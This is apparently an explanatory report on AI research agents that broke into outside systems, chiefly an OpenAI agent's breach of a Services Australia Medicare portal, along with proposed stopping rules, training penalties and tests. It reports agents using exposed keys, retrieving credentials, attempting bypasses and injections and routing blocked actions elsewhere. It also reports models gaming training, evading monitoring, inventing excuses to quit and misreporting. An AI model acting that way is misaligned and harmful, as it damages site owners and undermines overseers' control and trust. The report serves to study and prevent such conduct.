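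The model struggled to find these figures. It discovered a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia. There it ran commands, read source code and technical information, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. According to OpenAI, the model was looking for the spending figures throughout.

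Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI also found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

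OpenAI's statement covers four Australian bodies, and what happened at each was quite different:

| Body | What OpenAI's agents did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Gained non-public access, ran commands and wrote files | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Sent requests through a public mapping tool | Website settings, logs and other technical data |
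| Victorian Department of Health | Found and used an exposed access key | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics and separately tried to bypass access controls | Apparently public statistics; the bypass attempts failed |

Information Age reports that the agent behind the Medicare breach tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Services Australia. The attempts that Transluce found came a day or two after the breach, so they are probably separate.

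### Did training teach agents to escalate?

One explanation is that the agents' tasks rewarded only the right answer. Suppose a training task gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Once the permitted methods have failed, an agent that honestly reports failure scores 0, while one that tries an attack with a 1% chance of producing the answer scores 0.01 on average, however much harm the attack does.

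Reinforcement learning can turn this small difference into a habit, because it makes actions that preceded a reward more likely. If agents tried a forbidden workaround in 10,000 runs and it succeeded in 1% of them, training would reinforce the workaround on 100 occasions and would never reward the honest reports.

The order of events fits this explanation. The earliest records Cable and colleagues found, from November 2025, show bursts of apparently simple attempts to look up theme-park and Thai government data. In March 2026, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested them directly, then tried through another service, and finally built an elaborate workaround. Attacks followed in May and June. The researchers write that this is "consistent with, but does not prove" learning over one or more training runs. They are less sure that the November requests came from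 the same agents.

Other explanations fit the same dates. Later models may have been more capable of attacking a site, or they may have had harder questions. None of the attacks in Transluce's records is known to have worked, and a failed attack earns no reward. Training may instead have rewarded the milder workarounds that did return data, and the agents may have extended that habit to attacks. Only someone with the training records and scores could check this.

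Models from several developers have shown this behaviour. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a report that models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get past registration and bot checks on a US Environmental Protection Agency website during benchmark runs. The report did not establish that any attempt succeeded. The models may have learned the habit from similar training, or they may have a more general tendency to treat any obstacle as part of the task.

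After its models attacked outside systems during security exercises, Anthropic looked for a cause in their training. It found biased reasoning in some training runs, but the bias didn't become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the tasks in those runs directly rewarding it. This result is about how models interpret evidence, not how often they escalate, so we can infer little from it about OpenAI's research agents.

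### Blaming the containment and the websites

A rival view is that the incidents had more to do with poor containment and weak websites than with what the agents had learned. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Gibson reports that after the Australian breaches, OpenAI added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access.

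The security of the websites also matters. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asks how ready government systems are for increasingly capable agents and who is responsible for securing those systems. Exploiting the Medicare flaw required no account or password, so a human attacker might also have found it. The Education Department's site, however, withstood the injection attempt.

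The Medicare breach required an agent willing to attack, a route to the internet and a flaw in the website, and removing any one of these would have prevented it. Site security largely explains why one attempt succeeded and the others failed, but not why agents made the attempts during tasks that had nothing to do with security.

Containment is the most reliable remedy during training because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but it helps much less in deployment. A shop's agent has to reach the payment provider's live system, and an agent asked for current statistics has to visit websites. The operator can block some addresses and actions, but the agent will still meet refusals on sites it has good reason to visit.

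### A way to end the task

Some agents may escalate partly because they have no way to give up. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In another, the internal research model's assigned target shut down while the model was working. When Anthropic replayed part of that run with unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for other, simulated targets instead of abandoning the task.

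Anthropic then tested instructions that let the model end the task with a particular command if it believed a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid justification, but it would face no penalty for quitting. In replays from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it always quit within four turns. In replays from a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

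This suggests that an exit works best when the agent can use it at the first sign of trouble. The later replays started from a transcript in which the model had already begun to form a theory about its surroundings, so it had something else to try. But the two starting points also differed in other ways. At the earlier one, the model had just learned that its target was gone, which is an ideal reason to quit.

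The experiment involved one model in one failed exercise. It doesn't show how often a model would use the exit on a task it could have finished. A shop wouldn't want its agent to quit because a payment page took ten seconds to load. The requirement to justify quitting may help if someone checks the justifications.

Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In every case the newer models had first correctly stated that their environment was simulated, so the rate on real systems could be quite different.

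### Reminding the agent of its limits

An operator can also repeat the limits during the task. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and added a message from the user. It stated that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope and told the model not to interact with any others. The effect depended on how recently the model had received the message:

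| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

During those three turns, the model got no new evidence about the limits. It only continued its own work, which Anthropic suspects created a kind of momentum. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern.

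An instruction at the start of a long task is therefore poor protection by the hundredth step. If the rates in the table carry over, repeating the reminder every four turns would make the agent stop about 58% of the time on average, assuming a harmful step is equally likely at any turn. The rate would be 90% if the operator's software added the reminder immediately before each risky action. Nobody has tested whether the reminder loses its effect after hundreds of repetitions, so it makes sense to save it for risky actions, such as contacting a new system or using a password for the first time.

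Even the most recent reminder failed in one replay out of ten, so a separate check that can block an action is a useful backstop. Anthropic found that the check in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

### A stopping rule

An agent can decide how to stop before it starts, when it has not yet invested any effort in a forbidden method. A workable rule has five parts:

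1. **List the permitted ways and set a budget.** The list comes from the agent's scope, and the budget limits requests, money and time across all copies working on the question.
2. **Identify the kind of failure.** If the information is missing, the agent can try another source on the list. If a page is broken, it can retry a set number of times. If the owner has refused access, the agent should give up on that route or ask the owner for permission. It should not look for a way round.
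3. **Don't add a new way without permission.** The agent must be able to name who allowed it. A key or password found during the search doesn't count as permission.
4. **Watch for requests that no ordinary user would send.** If an input's main purpose is to make someone else's system misbehave, the agent should stop at once.
5. **Stop when the list or the budget runs out, and report.** The agent should also stop earlier if the remaining options are no longer worth trying.

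An agent can estimate whether another search is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some permitted source has the answer and, if so, each search has a 30% chance of finding it. The first search has a 15% chance of success. After four failures, the chance that the answer is available falls to 0.5 × 0.7⁴/(0.5 × 0.7⁴ + 0.5), or about 19%, so the fifth search has a 5.8% chance of success. If that fails too, the sixth has a 4.3% chance. If the answer is worth £10 and each search costs 50p, the fifth search is just worthwhile, with an expected value of 58p, but the sixth is not, with an expected value of 43p.

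A more valuable answer would justify more permitted searches, but never a forbidden one.

In the Education Department case, a budget of a few hundred requests would have been more than enough to find eight figures. If the agents had shared that budget, it would have stopped them long before they reached 200,000 requests. The fourth part of the rule would have forbidden the injection attempt even if it had been only the agents' tenth request. In the Medicare case, the model could have searched published tables all day, but it should have stopped when the only remaining route led into the non-public part of the site.

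An agent that follows the rule will sometimes miss an answer it was entitled to, because some apparent refusals are only faults. A site may, for example, show an "access denied" page because its login system is down. Persistence is also much of what makes an agent useful, and good researchers don't give up when the first source fails. But the rule lets the agent try as many permitted sources as the budget allows, and the user can widen the scope after reading its report. Stopping a search unnecessarily usually only delays the user, which is better than risking days of investigation for the website's owner.

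### Reporting a failure

An agent that should stop can go wrong by breaking in, but also by guessing, which hides the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes guessed on HiL-Bench, submitting its work even though it had recognized that it was stuck. The agent should instead report the failure clearly and leave the principal able to act on it.

Suppose the public tables had given spending on skin medicines only for Victoria as a whole, and a login page had blocked access to the local figures. The model could have reported:

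> I couldn't find spending per person on skin medicines for individual Victorian communities. The published tables give only a statewide figure, which I haven't used to estimate local ones. I made 34 requests to two public websites and changed nothing on either. One requires a login to see local data, so I stopped there. The local figures may exist, and Services Australia could tell you whether it releases them.

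The agent's report opens with the failure, so a hurried reader won't mistake the state figure for the answer. It distinguishes information the agent couldn't reach from information that doesn't exist. It explains why the agent stopped, so the user can see whether a login, a larger budget or a different question would help. It also lists what the agent found and any effects the agent had on its environment.

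If the agent has already overstepped its limits, its report should start with that. It should list the systems the agent reached, the data and credentials it obtained, and anything it wrote, with times. The agent shouldn't go back into the system to clean up, since that would be another unauthorised act and could destroy evidence. The principal or operator then has to tell the system's owner.

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach shows how this last step can go wrong. The company had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. According to Information Age, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for public tips on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.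 *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded on 6 October that it had botched its handling of the incident.

Australia may set a deadline for such reports. It has accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government didn't publish the review's findings, so most of what the public knows about the agent's actions still comes from OpenAI.

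The email of 10 September also differed from OpenAI's later account on whether the model had accessed credentials. In the email, OpenAI mentioned a small test file that the model had created, but said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. In its statement of 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It may have learned this only as its review continued. But an owner who reads that no credentials were involved has less reason to change them, so a first report should separate what the sender has ruled out from what it is still checking.

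## Training an agent to prefer non-intrusive ways of learning

Instructions and budgets restrain an agent from outside, and reminders lose their effect within a few steps. A developer can also train the agent to observe before it probes. The main methods are to penalise probes and side effects, train on matched examples, and teach the reasons for restraint. Most of the evidence comes from related habits, such as checking a system before changing it or knowing when to stop asking questions, so much of what follows about choosing between reading and probing is inference.

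### Putting a price on probes

Suppose reading finds the right answer 80% of the time and probing finds it 90% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and probing is free, training will favour probing. Any charge above 0.10 per probe makes reading the better choice. But if a right answer earns 10, probing gains an extra 1 on average, and a small charge no longer deters it:

| Reward for a right answer | Charge per probe | Average score from reading | Average score from probing |
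|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 8.00 | 8.85 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 8.00 | 7.50 |

The right penalty depends on how much harm the probe does. If the harm amounts to 0.15 and the answer really is worth 10, the agent should probe. If the probe might lock a customer out of an account, a penalty of 1.50 may be more accurate. The developer therefore has to measure harm and success on the same scale. If the developer sets a reward of 10 only because the task is hard, the agent learns to disturb people for answers that aren't worth the disturbance.

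The agent can also read first and probe only if reading fails. Suppose that probing works wherever reading does, and also in half of the cases where reading fails. The combined policy then succeeds 90% of the time and incurs the charge only in the 20% of tasks where reading fails. With a reward of 1 and a charge of 0.15, it scores 0.87 on average, more than either method alone. It is the best policy for any charge between 0 and 0.50. Above 0.50, the agent scores higher by giving up when reading fails, so a developer who sets the charge very high to be safe would train the agent never to probe.

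Penalizing probes works only if the agent notices when reading has failed. An agent that trusts an outdated page won't probe, however small the penalty. It would help if the agent had good estimates of how likely it is to be right, like those in Calibrate-Then-Act.

A run that includes a forbidden probe should receive no reward, even if the answer is right. If the only consequence were a penalty of 1.50, the agent could still gain reward overall by issuing a real refund that the shop had forbidden, whenever the answer was valuable enough.

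### What happened when researchers charged for actions

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closest to testing this kind of training directly. It starts with a weakness in a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. Suppose four attempts all find the answer, but two of them each send a real refund to get it. A reward for the answer alone scores all four equally. With a penalty of 0.15 per refund, the rewards become 1, 1, 0.85 and 0.85, and training favours the attempts that sent none. The penalty also distinguishes between failed attempts that sent different numbers of refunds.

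Li and Shi trained small models on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. A fixed program checked each action against rules such as reading something before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. It penalized the action that broke a rule and credited the action that satisfied one. Models trained only on outcomes broke the rules in nearly every run. With the penalties and credits, nearly all runs had no violations, and the models still succeeded at most tasks.

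On Terminal-Bench, the same method penalised destructive commands such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The model trained this way took about 13 productive actions per run, compared with about 4 for the model trained on outcomes alone, so it wasn't simply doing less.

However, both models solved only about a tenth of the Terminal-Bench tasks. A more capable agent might discover that a destructive shortcut often works, which would give it a stronger reason to accept the penalty. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test a highly capable model. Li also works at Pine AI, a company that develops agents that act for people in the real world. The rule about reading before changing something is close to the preference for reading over probing, but an agent could obey the rule by briefly checking an account and then sending an unnecessary test payment.

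A penalty without any reward for finishing the task reduced success to zero in every training run, because an agent could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Removing both the credits and a few example runs that showed the right behaviour made the results less reliable. But Li and Shi warn that rewarding a general habit, such as reading before writing, can eventually hold a model back, because the model over-optimises the habit once it has mastered the task. For example, an agent given a credit of 0.05 for every page it reads could get more reward from 100 irrelevant pages than from the one it needs. The developer could instead give credit only once for a check that the task requires, and phase the credit out when the habit is established.

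### Penalising side effects

Li and Shi had to write their rules by hand, and nobody can list every harmful probe in advance. Older research tried to avoid such lists by measuring how much an agent changes its surroundings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the two best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalises an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach:

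Penalty = (1/*N*) Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here *s* is the state after the agent's action, *s′* is the state if it had done nothing, and the sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 0 if the agent can't get there, and otherwise shrinks with the number of steps needed. Suppose there are ten possible states and R is either 0 or 1. If deleting a file that has no backup makes four states unreachable, the penalty is 0.4. If the agent moves the file and can move it back, the penalty is 0.

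Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in tiny grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner where the agent can't get it back out. With the penalty, the agent took a longer route that left the box movable.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, asks instead how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

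Penalty = (λ/*Z*) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest score the agent could later get on an extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. *Z* keeps the scale consistent and can be the sum of the scores after doing nothing. Suppose an agent could score 10 on one extra goal and 6 on another if it did nothing, but 10 and 2 after a probe. The scores differ by 4 in total, so the penalty is λ × 4/16, or 0.25λ. The extra goals needn't be goals that anyone has, because an action that greatly affects many arbitrary goals probably also affects the things people care about.

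Turner and colleagues found that this approach avoided side effects in small worlds. They then tried it in SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With a single randomly generated extra goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

Those agents moved around in games and were not language models. A developer can't list every state of a payment company's systems or calculate the best score an agent could reach from each one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* partly solves this problem. It builds on Turner's measure but accepts any scoring function in place of the Q-values. It also adjusts λ during operation to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. A developer could therefore use a score that a language model can estimate, though the guarantee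 would be only as reliable as the score.

Either measure could also miss many of a probe's effects, depending on what the description of the world includes. If it includes only account balances, a one-penny refund that the shop later takes back counts as having no lasting effect. If it also records whether the customer has received a puzzling notification, the refund makes the state in which they haven't received one permanently unreachable. Neither formula has a separate term for tipping someone off, and both could miss an agent quietly reading private messages.

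Attainable utility preservation can also discourage learning, because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If the developer estimates ability scores from what the agent currently knows, reading a useful manual raises several of them, and the method penalises the agent for learning. To avoid this, the scores would have to reflect changes in the world but not in the agent's knowledge.

### Matched examples

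Another method is to show the model pairs of runs that are alike except in how the agent got its information. If most of the examples that probe also happen to be long, or to concern refunds, the model may learn to avoid long runs or refunds. Matching removes these shortcuts. For the shop's refund question, the developer could use three pairs:

| Situation | First run | Second run | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
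| The logs show that the interface accepts refunds | Reads the logs | Sends a 1p refund | Reading the logs |
| The logs show no refunds, and the shop allows 1p tests | Guesses | Sends a 1p refund | Sending the refund |
| The logs show no refunds, and the shop forbids real ones | Reports that it couldn't find out | Sends a 1p refund | Reporting |

The second run is the same in every row, so the refund alone doesn't show whether the model was right. The model has to consider what the logs contained and what the shop allowed. If the developer left out the second pair, the model could get full marks by never probing.

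In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) used matched pairs of conversations to teach a model when it knows enough to stop asking questions. They started with simulated doctor-patient conversations in which one question and its answer raised the rate of correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. Then they had GPT-4o replace that question with others until the rate fell below 30%. The right decision was to stop in the original conversation and to continue in the altered one. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each decision.

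Liu and colleagues got about 1,950 conversations from the pairs. They then added earlier points from other conversations, where the right decision was to continue, for a total of 4,780 examples. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on these examples and compared it with a copy trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

The ordinary copy learned to stop asking questions as conversations got longer, regardless of what the patient had said. The model trained on pairs tended to stop just after the decisive answer, and its conversations led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which differed from its training cases. On those conditions, the ordinary copy and the untrained model both did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

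The explanations had a less certain effect. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could tell 102 original and altered conversations apart. The untrained model was right 56.7% of the time, the model trained on pairs alone 84.9%, and the model trained on pairs with explanations 66.3%. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, and the model trained with explanations did best, with 77.4% against 64.5%. They take this as a sign that explanations help a model generalise, but the second test used only about 30 conversations, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

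CaRT shows that training on pairs can teach a small model to recognise when it has enough information. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for agents that probe, because the experiment treated every question as equally intrusive and the model never had to choose between asking the patient and reading the patient's notes.

### When agents explore too little

CaRT teaches a model when to stop looking, whereas *Look Before You Leap*, which introduced the Explore-then-Act method, trains agents to look more. It measures exploration by coverage, the share of a checklist of places, objects and possible actions that the agent discovers. With no task to do, the small model Qwen3-4B covered an average of 28.5% of the checklist across three simulated worlds. After ordinary training on tasks, it covered only 18.8%.

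*Look Before You Leap* then alternated between task training and exploration training, with five task attempts for each exploration attempt, and rewarded the exploration attempts for coverage. Average task success was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% for task training alone, and reached 79.5% when the agent explored before starting the task. In failed runs, adding exploration training to ordinary training lowered the repeated-action rate from 63.4% to 24.9% and raised the error-recovery rate from 0% to 20.1%.

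Without exploration training, Qwen3-4B scored 2.2 points lower when it explored first, apparently because its shallow, repetitive notes interfered with the task. This fits the idea behind CaRT that extra information can distract a model.

The two methods can suit different agents, or even the same agent, which might ask a person too many questions while ignoring half of its tools. But neither method accounts for how the agent obtains information. In a simulated kitchen, opening a cupboard does no more harm than reading a label, but an agent trained the same way on a live payment service would have a reason to try every command once, even those that could do harm.

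A developer could keep the reward for coverage and add a penalty for intrusion. With 20 facts on the checklist, each new fact earns 0.05. If reading carries no penalty and a live test subtracts 0.06, the agent nets 0.05 for finding a fact in the documentation and -0.01 for finding it with a test. If the task also requires that fact, the reward for success can still make the test worthwhile. Neither experiment tried this combination.

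### Teaching reasons and character

A developer can't prepare a matched pair for every system an agent will encounter. Developers who teach an agent why it shouldn't disturb strangers hope it will apply that reasoning to systems it has never seen.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this on more dramatic behaviour, using fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also contained careful reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%.

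In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice, so the model itself was never tempted. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

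Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well. With a large, well-made set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The advice about probing might be for an employee who finds an old password and wonders whether it still works. A good answer would explain who owns the account, how a failed attempt might affect that person, and who the employee could ask. The developer would then test whether a model trained on such advice leaves passwords alone when working as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and they don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

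The reasons may also affect which lesson a model learns from its examples. An agent that sees many runs in which reading works better than a test refund could conclude that it should save its principal money, or that it shouldn't burden customers. These lessons lead to different actions when a probe costs the principal nothing but annoys everyone else. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Documents that explain whose losses and inconvenience matter could therefore make the same matched pairs more useful.

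### Rewarding an agent for accepting failure

Anthropic has tested a training method that comes closer to the situation of an agent considering a forbidden probe. The method takes an existing training task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The original and altered tasks resemble a matched pair, because the model has to notice the obstacle to know which response is right.

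Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Claude Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks meant to teach good behaviour, including some of this kind. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (lower is better) in 12 simulated scenarios that were not part of the training. The average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which hadn't had this extra training, averaged 4.1.

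Biased reasoning is only part of the problem, because an agent can read the evidence fairly and still send a needless test payment. The scenarios also resembled the security exercises in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, and a language model scored them. This work is still more relevant to probing than the blackmail tests are, because the training rewarded an agent for leaving an obstacle alone.

It's uncertain how far this training carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Results from Kutasov and colleagues partly support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on temptations like those in the blackmail tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar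 situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more hopeful results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations and on larger models. But those problems already had good public benchmarks. A developer who wants to reduce intrusive probing in the same way first needs a good measure of it, and should keep some of the tests out of training.

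### How the training can go wrong

The easiest way for an agent to avoid a penalty for intrusive probing is to do nothing. It might declare a question unanswerable after one search, particularly if its training has rewarded it for accepting failure. Something similar happened in Mythos 5's training. Anthropic's classifiers flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of runs for biased reasoning, depending on the stage of training, and in 18.6% of the flagged cases the model had invented an excuse to give up. A developer can discourage this by mixing impossible tasks with similar ones that an agent can solve if it persists, and by giving no reward for a false report of failure.

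Anthropic worried about laziness when it trained Mythos 5. It made one version with early examples of its impossible tasks and another without them. The second was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it despite slightly worse results on alignment tests. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake and doubts that they were a major cause of laziness. The versions differed in two ways, so it's unclear how much of the improvement in usability came from asking fewer questions.

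An agent can also avoid live tests by burdening its user with questions. If a live test carries a penalty of 0.15 and a question carries none, the agent gains by asking about everything, including what it could have read in a log. Questions therefore need a penalty too, based on the time they take. But a penalty alone won't teach an agent to ask when it should. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained agents learned to ask when an unfamiliar task left it unclear which contact the user meant. The paper concludes that agents need positive examples of asking, so some of the matched pairs should favour a question over a confident guess.

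If the penalty for probing depends on how an agent describes its action, some agents may learn to relabel probes, for example by calling a test refund a "status check". Models already make such arguments. In Anthropic's tests, one form of biased reasoning was to claim that publishing a package to a registry isn't really attacking it. Reasoning that the tests wouldn't check for a violation was the most common form during Mythos 5's training, accounting for 42.1% of flagged cases. The penalty should depend on what the agent does, including any change caused by an action that appears only to read data.

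Routing a probe through another service has the same purpose. A penalty on only the agent's own requests would miss a test payment that a second agent sends for it or a page that a web service opens for it. The agents that looked for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried another service when their direct requests failed. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack with a system that blocked harmful actions, the model often tried similar actions by another route, though its variations were fairly simple. In training, the developer can count every request that reaches the target and penalize the agent that caused it.

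Broken training tasks can undo all of these measures. When the intended solution to some of Mythos 5's simulated computer tasks was unavailable, the model sometimes guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts. It justified this by saying, correctly, that the websites were simulated, but a model with that habit could do real damage if it mistook a real website for a simulated one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, the model became willing to attack simulated outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring.

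Concealment is the hardest failure to correct because it removes the evidence a developer would use to correct it. A penalty for being noticed can encourage an agent to hide its probes, and even a reward for honesty can backfire. During training, Claude Mythos Preview learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn such a reward, and Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and other unwanted behaviors. A developer should base the penalty for probing on records the agent can't edit, and keep at least one monitor whose results never affect the reward.

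A grader can usually detect intrusive probes from an agent's actions and their effects, without seeing its reasoning. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives its grader the whole run, including the reasoning, so that it can penalise an unsafe step that grading the answer alone would miss. But Anthropic tries not to train on a model's reasoning, because this could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. Reasoning can also mislead a grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its attack when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, actions and results. Keeping the reasoning out of grading also leaves it available as evidence for investigators.

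## Testing how an agent gathers information

A developer who has trained an agent to avoid intrusive probes needs to check whether the training worked. Counting probes isn't enough, because an agent that sends none may have good judgement or may give up whenever it can't find the answer by reading. Tasks whose answers are already in the logs can't distinguish the two. A better test gives the agent several versions of the same task that differ only in what the agent must do to find the answer.

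### Four versions of one task

Suppose a company asks its agent whether any member of staff still reads the messages that customers send to an old complaints address. The agent can read the mail system's settings and the company's policies, and it can send email. The tester builds four versions:

| Version | What the agent would find | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The settings name the person who reads the messages | Read the settings and answer |
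| Permitted probe | The settings don't mention the address. Policy allows one labelled test email, and a person replies to it | Send the email and answer |
| Forbidden probe | The settings don't mention the address. Policy forbids test emails, because each message opens a formal complaint, but a person would reply to one | Report that it couldn't find out, and why |
| No answer | The settings don't mention the address. Policy allows one test email, but it gets only an automatic reply, which would arrive whether or not anyone reads the messages | Stop after one email and report that it couldn't find out |

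The agent gets the same request and the same tools each time, and nobody tells it which version it has.

In the forbidden-probe version, the email must go through if the agent sends it. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the mail system blocks forbidden emails. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule in its benchmark, where agents can, for example, delete files they are not authorized to delete.

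The permitted-probe version also shows whether the agent is capable of probing. An agent that doesn't email the address because it can't work out how hasn't shown restraint. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by pairing each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin and scoring an agent's safety on a risky task only if it can complete the twin.

The tester also has to decide where to state the rule. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage setting out what the user had authorised. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped with the passage, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. A tester who writes "don't email this address" in the request may therefore learn only that the agent can follow a clear instruction. A more realistic test puts the rule in a policy document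 that a careful agent would check, and the tester can run some copies with the rule in the request for comparison.

The facts in the test should also be invented, because a model that already knows the answer can give it in all four versions without probing. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed essential tools from existing benchmark tasks and found that several models could still produce the right answers, which suggests they had memorised them.

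### What to measure

The four versions support five measures:

- *Needless probes* are the share of readable runs in which the agent probes anyway.
- *Missed useful probes* are the share of permitted-probe runs in which the agent guesses or gives up without making the probe.
- *Forbidden probes* are the share of runs, in any version, in which the agent tries a probe that it isn't allowed to make. Failed attempts count.
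- *Harm-weighted footprint* is the total of everything the agent left behind or used up, with each item multiplied by a weight for how much harm it does.
- *Honesty of the final report* is the share of runs in which the agent's report matches the logs on what it found, how it found it and what it did.

The weights matter because a simple count of actions can rank a more harmful agent as less harmful. Suppose the tester measures harm in minutes of other people's time and gives a page read a weight of 0.01, an email to a clerk 5 and an unnecessary formal complaint 60. An agent that reads 40 pages has a footprint of 0.4. An agent that sends one forbidden email has a footprint of 65 if both the email and complaint weights apply. People may disagree about the weights, so the tester should publish the raw counts alongside the total.

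*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a similar idea to grade agents that operate a screen. An unrequested side effect, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, almost always makes the run a failure. It also lowers a separate score for how the agent worked, and more serious side effects lower that score more.

Honesty is easiest to test when the agent lacks one piece of evidence but can still do most of the job. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes twelve data-analysis tasks with a variant of this kind, in which a simulated data steward refuses to release one batch of data or withholds a target value. The test is whether the agent's report acknowledges the gap. The agent also needs to know that stopping is acceptable, and the instructions for these tasks say that a report won't lose marks for being short.

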